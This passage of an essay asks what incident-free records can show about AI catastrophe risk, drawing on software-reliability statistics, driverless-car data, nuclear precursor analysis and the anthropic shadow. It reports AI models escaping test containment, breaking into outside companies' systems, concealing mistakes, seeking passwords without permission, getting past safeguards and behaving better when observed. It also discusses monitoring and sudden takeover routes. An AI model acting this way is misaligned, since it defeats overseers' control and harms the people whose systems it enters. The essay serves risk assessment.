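Critics put the intuition behind the puzzle to King, arguing that a long enough run of breakdowns would convince anybody of the shadow, so a short run must be weak evidence for it. King replied that a long run would instead suggest some cause that keeps stopping the machine, such as a saboteur. Suppose we initially give such a cause a one-in-a-million chance, it would stop every attempt, and each breakdown multiplies its odds by 10. After five breakdowns, the hidden cause is still less likely than bad luck, but after ten it is about 10,000 times as likely.

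The details of the breakdowns would help to identify the cause. If the same cleaning company unplugged the machine every time, the obvious explanation would be carelessness, and the breakdowns would not be evidence about the physics. If accidents became more frequent whenever the engineers planned to use more energy, we might suspect a protector who knew something about the danger. The missing observers don't explain anything in either case. The next attempt will probably succeed if the earlier breakdowns were luck, but it will probably fail if something protective is causing them.

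The same reasoning applies to nuclear false alarms. If dozens of them have come to nothing, the most likely explanation is that something usually stops them. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary in 1980, credited "human safeguards" when he tried to reassure President Carter, and CRASSH remarks that cool heads tend to prevail. In the formula for near misses, this lowers the estimate of lethality. But such protection is reassuring only while it lasts. Brown's safeguards depended on people having time to compare the computers' messages with the sensors, and the outcome on B-59 depended on Arkhipov still being on the tower when the captain turned to go below.

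## Incident-free periods with AI systems

General-purpose AI has a much shorter record than nuclear weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people have used such systems on a large scale for about four years, without a catastrophe comparable to a nuclear war. Suppose someone gives even odds to the annual rate of AI catastrophe being 0.1% or 1%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 99.6% at the lower rate and 96.1% at the higher one, so this outcome is about 1.04 times as likely at the lower rate. That would raise their probability of the lower rate from 50% to 50.9%.

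The 62 years without nuclear war favour an annual hazard rate of 0.1% over one of 1% by 1.75 to 1, and it would take 333 such years to reach 20 to 1. Four years without an AI catastrophe are better evidence against very high rates, and favour 0.1% over 50% by about 7 to 1. But if the chance of catastrophe each year were 53%, there would still be a 5% chance of four years without one, so 53% is the 95% upper limit on the annual chance. These calculations involve no selection effect, and would be the same for a disaster that everyone survived.

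The number of uses may seem a better measure than years, since AI systems handle a vast number of requests in four years. A billion uses without an incident sounds much more impressive than four years without one. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have long studied how much they can infer from such records.

### How long a clean test has to be

A common target for critical systems on civil aircraft is fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever show that software meets such a target.

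They used a gamma prior with shape a and rate b, as in the nuclear example. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

Setting a to 1 and b to zero represents someone with no prior knowledge. The chance that software runs for a further time t without failure, after running for t₀ without one, is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. This person would need to see a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, to give even odds on a billion more. After four clean years with AI, the same formula gives an 80% chance of a fifth. That is a poor forecast, because everyone knows at least something about AI, but it shows how little the record supports by itself.

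Prior knowledge helps only if it is already strong enough to support nearly the whole conclusion. In one of their examples, an engineer has tested software for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million hours without failure. A gamma prior with a shape of 0.11 and a rate of 837 hours gives that result, but it puts the chance of lasting a million hours at 45.8% before the test begins. Among the priors that give the same result, those with larger shapes start even closer to 50%.

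In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered testing many copies at once. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10^−9, the average time to a failure is about 10^10 hours, which would take one copy over a million years and 10,000 copies 114 years. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

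AI models are much cheaper to copy than flight computers. A million copies running day and night would accumulate 10^10 hours in about 14 months. If each hour were a separate trial, AI developers could test for failure rates too low for the engineers of 1993 to measure.

Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. Developers might similarly simulate a decision that an AI system will seldom face, provided the simulation is realistic. But testers must also check whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

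### The worst prior that fits

The surgeons' 3/n rule gives an upper limit on a rate without using a prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) contrasts such limits with Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the rate is below the limit. Bayesian confidence requires a prior, but an assessor can seldom justify a complete one and may be able to defend only a few points on the distribution, such as an 80% prior probability that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

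Conservative Bayesian inference keeps those few points fixed, considers every prior consistent with them, and takes the least favourable result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare it with a uniform prior on the chance of failure per trial. Under the uniform prior, after k failure-free trials, the chance that the next m are also failure-free is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1). The conservative version uses that prior only to set the probability that the chance of failure per trial lies in each of three ranges. The table gives the number of failure-free trials needed, and its last column covers three choices of boundaries between the ranges.

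| Claim about future trials | Clean trials, uniform prior | Clean trials, least favourable prior |
|---|---|---|
| 99% chance that the next 46 are clean | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| 90% chance that the next 500 are clean | 4,602 | 41,140 to 49,322 |
| 82% chance that the next 1,000 are clean | 4,602 | 43,119 to 51,882 |

The least favourable prior requires about ten times as much testing. In the case that needs 46,861 trials, it puts nearly all the initial probability on a failure rate of about one in 4,200. That rate is dangerous because it is just low enough to have some chance of going unnoticed in the test. A much higher rate would almost certainly have produced a failure during the test, and a much lower one would cause few failures afterwards.

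### Harms frequent enough to count

Driverless cars cause injuries often enough for people to estimate the rate directly. According to Waymo figures reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company's cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. With that many crashes, chance alone leaves the reduction between about 79% and 84%, if the figure for human drivers is right.

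The comparison with human drivers is debatable, but other researchers can check it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The two reductions differ, but both are much too large to be due to chance.

Deaths are rarer, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. According to *Certified Control* (2021), driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who have about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo claimed 20 million miles at the time. Its mileage has now nearly reached 275 million, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

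The same fleet can have an excellent record for injuries and an inconclusive one for deaths. Even a fleet of this size may provide very little evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a century.

### When past operation counts

All these calculations assume that past trials resemble future ones. For a clean record to count in full, four things have to be true:

- The system is the same one that built up the record.
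- People use it under the same conditions.
- Somebody would have noticed the failures.
- The trials were independent of one another.

AI systems often fail to meet these conditions, for reasons that have nothing to do with whether observers survive.

### A new model every few months

Suppose someone's prior for the annual rate of AI catastrophe is a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 10 years, so that their estimate is 10%. A year without a catastrophe lowers it to 1/11, or 9.1%. But if the current model came out only two months ago and the earlier models' records don't count, the estimate falls only to 9.8%. If developers then replace that model, the estimate goes back to 10%, or higher if the new model can do more harm.

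*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes the same distinction for driverless cars. It uses a constant failure rate only for a finished version in unchanging conditions, and allows the rate to change after a major update, such as thoroughly retraining a component that learns from data. It also suggests why some of the old record might still apply after such an update. If separate safety systems prevent most accidents and stay the same, the car's overall failure rate may hardly change when the learning component does. The equivalent for AI would be access controls and monitoring that work equally well on the old and new models.

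A new AI model can consistently succeed at a task that an earlier model always failed. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the earliest of the three, failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed (an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth), and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

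If Sol had failed 12 runs, someone with a uniform prior who treated its successor as the same system would have put the chance of success on the next run at one in 14, and the chance of 12 successes in a row at about one in 5 million. The arithmetic would have been correct, but it would have used Sol's failures to predict how a different system would perform.

A model may have a clean record because it was unable to cause a catastrophe, or because it was able to and something prevented it. If it was unable to, its record is no evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. Four years without an AI-caused catastrophe don't show which reason applies, though the earlier models were probably too weak to cause one.

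Developers also repair models after finding faults, but the old model's record does not necessarily underestimate the repaired model's safety. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Each further gain took more testing because the testers had already found the frequent faults. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

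A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it might be. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright that testers should be cautious about starting a fresh count after a repair. It is safer to assume that the repair achieved nothing and to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the count. For the claim about the next 46 trials, one failure then raises the number of trials required under the uniform prior from 4,602 to 9,229.

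### New uses for an old model

Even if a model stays the same, people may start using it for more dangerous work. Waymo's cars show how a change in conditions can affect safety. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led Californian regulators to intervene. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The low injury rate is compatible with the regulators' concern, because an average over 271 million miles can hide a serious weakness in conditions that make up a tiny part of those miles.

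*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a system's past record still counts as evidence after its operating context changes. In the paper's example, a car has driven without failure in winter, and an assessor wants to know whether, with unchanged software, its chance of failure per traffic scenario in summer is below one in 1,000. The assessor is 80% sure that the chance is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% sure that it is no higher in summer than in winter.

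Under the least favourable prior, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 clean summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. More winter driving soon stops helping, because it can't remove the one-in-ten doubt about whether summer is worse.

The exchange rate depends on the numbers they chose, and the example is about a change of season rather than a change of software. As an illustration, if the rate applied to the person who had two months with the current model and ten with earlier ones, the ten months would count as 1.2 months. The estimate would then fall from 10% to 9.7%, between the figures for discarding the old record and for counting it in full.

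For AI, a change of conditions could mean giving a model access to email or a laboratory, letting it run for days without supervision, or removing its safeguards. The Zero Energy tests took place with safeguards disabled. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. These results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company. But an incident-free record with safeguards in place is equally weak evidence about what would happen without them.

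People who want to misuse a model search for requests that work rather than choosing them at random. A million ordinary conversations without harm may therefore provide little evidence about the few requests a determined attacker would try.

### Failures that nobody sees

A car crash is hard to miss, but an AI system might introduce a security flaw that nobody exploits for years, or help someone with a dangerous project that never becomes public. If people notice only a fraction d of failures, the chance of no known failures in t years is e^(−dμt). A year without known failures, when people would notice half of all failures, is therefore equivalent evidence to six months without failures when they would notice every one. In the example with the 10% estimate, such a year would lower the estimate to 9.5% instead of 9.1%.

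Records can also omit important details of the failures that people do notice. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either lets a car continue or makes it brake. The monitor can brake when there is no danger or fail to brake when there is. If the log doesn't distinguish between these errors, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

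Some errors are hard to classify. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary. Similarly, when a safeguard stops an AI system from carrying out a suspicious action, developers may never learn whether they prevented a disaster or interrupted harmless work.

### A million copies of one mistake

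The calculation with a million copies assumed that each hour was a separate trial. But copies of a model share the same flaws. Suppose a flaw appears only when some outside event triggers it, and the event affects every copy at once. Then 14 months without an incident would count as only 14 months of evidence about that flaw, however many copies were running.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments* cites earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can significantly change the conservative method's results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to such cases.

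Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that their errors would differ. The programs were more reliable together than alone, but much less reliable than they would have been if they had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. This could also limit how much protection one AI model provides when it checks another, especially if both learned from similar data.

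### Past operation in safety cases

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that standards for industrial software and driverless cars encourage developers to include operating experience. Several industries also allow a developer to argue that a new system is no worse than an accepted one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that, in practice, assessors often either accept an old record in full or discard it.

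A developer could cite the safe deployment of earlier AI models in the safety case for a new one. Littlewood and Strigini analyse this kind of argument by treating each product as one trial of the developer's methods. If n products in a row have met the safety requirement and there is no other evidence, the next one has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it too. After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of falling short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the developer knows all ten met the requirement and that the new product is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

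Another approach is to release a system gradually. The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small amount of safe operation justifies a slightly larger amount, so that an early failure does limited damage. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which assumes no prior knowledge, a developer who wants a 95% chance of completing the next stage without a failure can extend total operation by only about 5% each time. Releasing a system to hundreds of millions of people on one day would produce evidence much faster but expose all of them to any flaw.

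Safety engineers can also rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear plants that never let assessors assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 clean trials would support that figure. Any further reliability had to come from separate protections. The corresponding approach for AI is to limit the harm a model could do if it failed, so that nobody needs to show that it almost never will.

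### Can a future catastrophe protect us?

*Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, a post by the blogger akarlin (2025), applies the anthropic shadow to AI differently. Karlin starts from the strong self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if your present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments in some reference class. He suggests that most of these moments belong to worlds that survive the arrival of AI more capable than people, because such worlds have long futures and may remember or simulate their past.

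He then supposes that such AI is close and very dangerous, and that making it safe is hard. If we are nevertheless probably in a world that survives, something is likely to delay AI before it can kill everyone. Karlin's main candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of advanced chips, and an AI-linked biological attack that made people reject the technology. He thinks a conventional war might delay AI by about five years and a nuclear war by several decades.

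Karlin accepts that the argument fails if the sampling assumption is false, and that it is irrelevant if AI is safe by default or many decades away. He also considers whether waiting might be more dangerous than going ahead, in which case most surviving worlds would have had no delay.

The main difficulty is that a selection effect applies to what survivors can find in their past, and the war he predicts is in our future. Suppose there are 10,000 worlds at our stage. In 100 of them a war will delay AI, and half of those will survive. In the other 9,900 there will be no war, and one in 100 will survive. Of the 149 surviving worlds, 50, or 34%, will have had a war. Historians in those 50 worlds may think the war saved them. But people living before any of this happens could be in any of the 10,000 worlds, and should put the chance of war at 1%.

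Karlin's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the simulations. If every surviving world later creates ten simulations of its past, whose inhabitants have experiences like ours, about 5% of the people in our situation will be in a history with a war. With 1,000 simulations for each surviving world, the figure is about 32%. Karlin asks whether simulated people would have experiences at all. Without the simulations, the sampling assumption leads back to the doomsday argument, under which a long future is less likely.

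A reader posting as Ape in the coat also objected, arguing that Karlin had renamed magical protection and that a theory in which prophecy comes true is probably wrong. Another reader, avturchin, was more sympathetic but thought a delay of five years was far too short. He thought the argument would work only if, for something like 1,000 years after the war, many people lived at roughly today's level of technology, so that they greatly outnumbered everyone who had lived before it. He imagined a world where drones constantly destroyed large computing centres.

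Even if Karlin is right, his argument is not reassuring about AI. The protection he predicts could kill a large part of humanity, and he expects it only because he thinks the AI would otherwise be deadly.

### Observer-ending and lesser harms

The absence so far of AI disasters that would leave most people alive is ordinary evidence on every view. If such a disaster would kill 1% of the population, selection could make a past without one at most 1.01 times as likely. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the harm occurs and how well the record meets the four conditions. People can measure the rate of injuries from driverless cars within a few years, and again after a major update. But they would probably go through many generations of models before seeing a disaster expected once in a century. They can learn more from smaller incidents, which are frequent enough to record.

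Anyone who can ask whether an observer-ending AI catastrophe has happened knows that it hasn't, so there is no risk of having missed one. The anthropic shadow could matter here, and someone who accepts SSA has a better case for it than with volcanoes, because the difficulty of controlling a very capable AI may be partly a fact about intelligence in general, which every civilisation would face. But as with nuclear war, people existed before the danger, so the case would still require a narrow reference class or a long future.

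The incident-free record of AI systems so far provides very little evidence for the anthropic shadow to remove. If annual rates of catastrophe of 0.1% and 1% start out equally likely, ordinary updating on four years without a catastrophe raises the probability of the lower rate to 50.9%, and the anthropic shadow at full strength would return it to 50%. The shortness of the record and the arrival of new models limit the evidence far more. A clean record alone would have to cover about 3,000 years, with systems no more dangerous than today's, to bring the 95% upper limit on the annual rate down to 0.1%.

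## AI incidents and near misses

AI systems have already been involved in many smaller accidents, and people survived to report them, so the anthropic shadow doesn't hide these events. They can still go unrecorded because a company keeps them secret or nobody notices them, and the people who compile the records may disagree about what counts as an incident.

### Two public collections

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, records harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report. Incidents are numbered, and the numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. Recent entries include a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, without hurting anyone, and a video that used AI to make a Slovenian surgeon appear to endorse a fake remedy.

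Booth (2026) describes the database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, and notes that reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. This rise is hard to interpret without knowing how much people used AI. If use doubled every year, a 50% rise in incidents would mean that the rate per use fell by a quarter each year. The count also depends on what the editors are working on. According to Atherton (2026), they added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but some were older events they found by going back through past coverage.

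The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, has a collection with about ten times as many entries. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,565 at the start of December 2026. Software finds them in news articles and labels each one as an incident, which has caused harm, or a hazard, which plausibly could. It applies these labels broadly, so the monitor doesn't necessarily cover ten times as many accidents. For example, a Dutch company's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI is listed as an incident, and Elon Musk's warnings that AI could wipe out humanity are listed as a hazard.

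Both collections rely on events becoming public, and many don't. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken problematic steps, such as evading safeguards. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it couldn't complete the task any other way. A public total that included all such cases would mostly reflect how much testing the companies do.

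The victims of an AI incident may not notice it. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models had left the test environment and reached real systems. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

We can be confident that AI has not yet caused a disaster that killed thousands of people, because one would be much harder to overlook than a near miss. However, any count of near misses is only a lower limit.

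### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the incidents covered include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly summarises catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

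These definitions require that someone has already been harmed. The law also covers one kind of near miss, which Wharton summarises as deliberate evasion of safeguards. The statute's wording is narrower, requiring the model to have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escaped from a test environment without deceiving anyone might not qualify.

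Most people will never read the reports, because *SB 53* exempts them from California's public records law.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it has led to, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so developers don't have to report most near misses.

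Some developers disclose more than they have to. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents, including some in which its models concealed mistakes or looked for passwords they had no permission to use. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also set itself deadlines of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, while complex cases can take longer. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told them that the industry had no common standard for disclosure. The earliest incident dated from October 2025 and took about 11 months to become public.

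### How nuclear regulators use near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a systematic method for learning from events that fall short of disaster, which its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes. A review group recommended in 1978 that the NRC make more use of operating records, and the NRC set up a programme to do so after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

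Nuclear power plants report unusual events, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts calculate how likely the event was to damage the reactor core, using a computer model of that plant if they need one. They treat the failures that happened as certain and assume the equipment that worked had its usual chance of failing.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power while one of its two emergency generators is broken. The other generator starts and nothing else goes wrong. If such a generator fails one time in 50, and operators then fail to restore power in time one time in 20, the event had a one-in-1,000 chance of damaging the core.

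When equipment is broken but nothing happens that requires it, analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if that increase is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2024 the NRC rated a faulty emergency generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania "white". The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page equates this rating with a probability between one in a million and one in 100,000.

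The NRC uses these figures to rank events and to see whether precursors are becoming more frequent. An analyst can also add the conditional probabilities and divide by the exposure to estimate an accident rate. When a reactor shutdown coincides with a broken component, the NRC keeps only the larger result to avoid counting the event twice.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the same method might apply to AI. A developer has run AI agents for two years without a catastrophe, and its records contain three kinds of event.

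| Event | Number in two years | Chance that each leads to catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks a rule inside its test environment | 200 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00002 |
| An agent reaches the internet without permission | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00010 |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00100 |
| Total | | | 0.00112 |

Dividing the total by two gives an annual risk of 0.056%. Without the near misses, we could only conclude from two years without a catastrophe, with 95% confidence, that the annual risk was below about 78%.

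Nearly all of this improvement comes from the assumed conditional probabilities, and the one break-in accounts for 89% of the total. If a break-in had a one-in-100 chance of leading to catastrophe, the estimate would be about 0.5% a year, and if the chance were one in 100,000, it would be 0.0065%. Missing reports matter much less. If the developer had noticed only half the events of each kind, the correct estimate would be double.

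### Why the probabilities are uncertain for AI

Nuclear engineers know roughly what has to fail before a reactor core is damaged, and they have long records of how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has a comparable list of the steps between an AI agent's escape and a catastrophe, and people don't agree on what the catastrophe would be. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts that safety arguments for AI will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

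Unlike generators, AI agents also sometimes look for ways around safety systems if it helps them finish a task. Executives told Mills that the agents often get past safeguards with techniques that may never have occurred to a human. This makes it risky to multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. Suppose three safeguards remain after an escape and each fails one time in ten. All three will fail one time in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one time in ten if whatever defeats one also defeats the others.

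Like a clean record, an estimate of the probability of catastrophe given an escape can go out of date with the next model, because the same escape by a more capable system could be much more dangerous.

### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the safeguards it now uses. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after two and a half hours.

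In this case, the containment failed but the monitoring worked. In a precursor analysis, an analyst would take the containment failure as given and estimate how easily the monitoring could have failed too. The analyst would then need to estimate what the model could have done before somebody stopped it, and how likely that was to grow into a catastrophe. The detection within 15 minutes is encouraging, but one success is weak evidence of how often the monitors would miss a similar escape.

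北京商报 reports that OpenAI considered the event less severe than its earlier ones but an important signal. The worst of those was in July, when OpenAI models under test escaped their containment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". An analyst would give the July event a higher conditional probability than the September one, because more safeguards had failed and the models had already broken into another company's systems. The order is clear enough, but an analyst couldn't tell from it whether the September figure should be one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

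The company has since changed the system, so even a correct figure for September would not apply to the next escape. It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. (That time doesn't include noticing the problem or deciding to give the order, so it is not directly comparable with the two and a half hours.)

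The number of pauses is a poor measure of danger, because a cautious developer may pause after an event that another would ignore, and a developer without good monitoring may never learn that it had a reason to pause.

Outsiders have had some chance to check OpenAI's account. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July event. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would give outside safety researchers the same access as employees, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

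### The argument from missing warnings

Adding up precursors can reveal only the routes to catastrophe that have precursors. People sometimes argue that all the important routes do. They say that if AI could cause a catastrophe, it would have caused lesser disasters first, and that it hasn't.

The absence of lesser disasters is stronger evidence of safety if a dangerous system would have been likely to cause one. Here, a lesser disaster means an AI accident that kills several hundred people. On a gradual route to catastrophe, the harm grows as AI systems become more capable, so at least one lesser disaster would probably come first. On a sudden route, AI systems do little harm until they reach some threshold, and the first serious failure is the catastrophe. The table uses invented probabilities for a period in which no lesser disaster has happened.

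| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of no lesser disaster | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not cause a catastrophe | 80% | 95% | 88.4% |
| Catastrophe by a gradual route | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Catastrophe by a sudden route | 10% | 90% | 10.5% |

The absence of lesser disasters favours safety over the gradual route by 9.5 to 1, but over the sudden route by only 1.06 to 1. The total probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to 11.6%, and the sudden route now accounts for 90% of that remaining probability. Even if the gradual route had been certain to produce a lesser disaster first, the total would have fallen only to 10.6%. Someone who starts out thinking that a sudden route is very unlikely can be much more reassured by the same evidence.

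An AI system that behaves better when people are observing it would also produce fewer warnings in tests than its behaviour elsewhere would justify.

Researchers disagree about which route is more plausible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions would therefore fail while the consequences were still small. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that methods for controlling weaker AI systems may fail on the first one capable of overpowering humanity, and that nobody would then get a second try.

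OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a case that fits the gradual view, in which small failures come first and people learn from them. When the company allowed limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It paused access, used the failures to develop better tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect such lessons to stop working at a level of capability that this model had not reached.

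The events of 2026 also make it harder to argue that there have been no warnings. Nobody has reported an AI accident on the scale in the table, but models have broken into an outside company and concealed their mistakes. Fried and Sabin report that some prominent technologists, including Anthropic's chief executive, fear that the Hugging Face break-in was just the beginning. Many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented many of the incidents. Mills found a similar split. Some people at OpenAI regarded the break-in as a one-off, while other researchers doubted that companies can prevent all such behaviour.

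Part of this disagreement is about how likely the incidents would have been if AI posed no risk of catastrophe. If careless security would have led to them anyway, they are weak evidence of that risk. Suppose they had a 90% chance of happening if AI is on course for a catastrophe. They would then raise the probability of catastrophe from 20% to only 27% if they had a 60% chance of happening otherwise, but to 53% if that chance was 20%. Chen told Fried and Sabin that both explanations were partly right, since the models had improved faster than OpenAI expected and its security had been inadequate.

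Repairs will make later incident records harder to interpret. If developers fix every fault that causes a small incident, small incidents should become rarer, but any fault whose first visible effect would be a catastrophe will remain.
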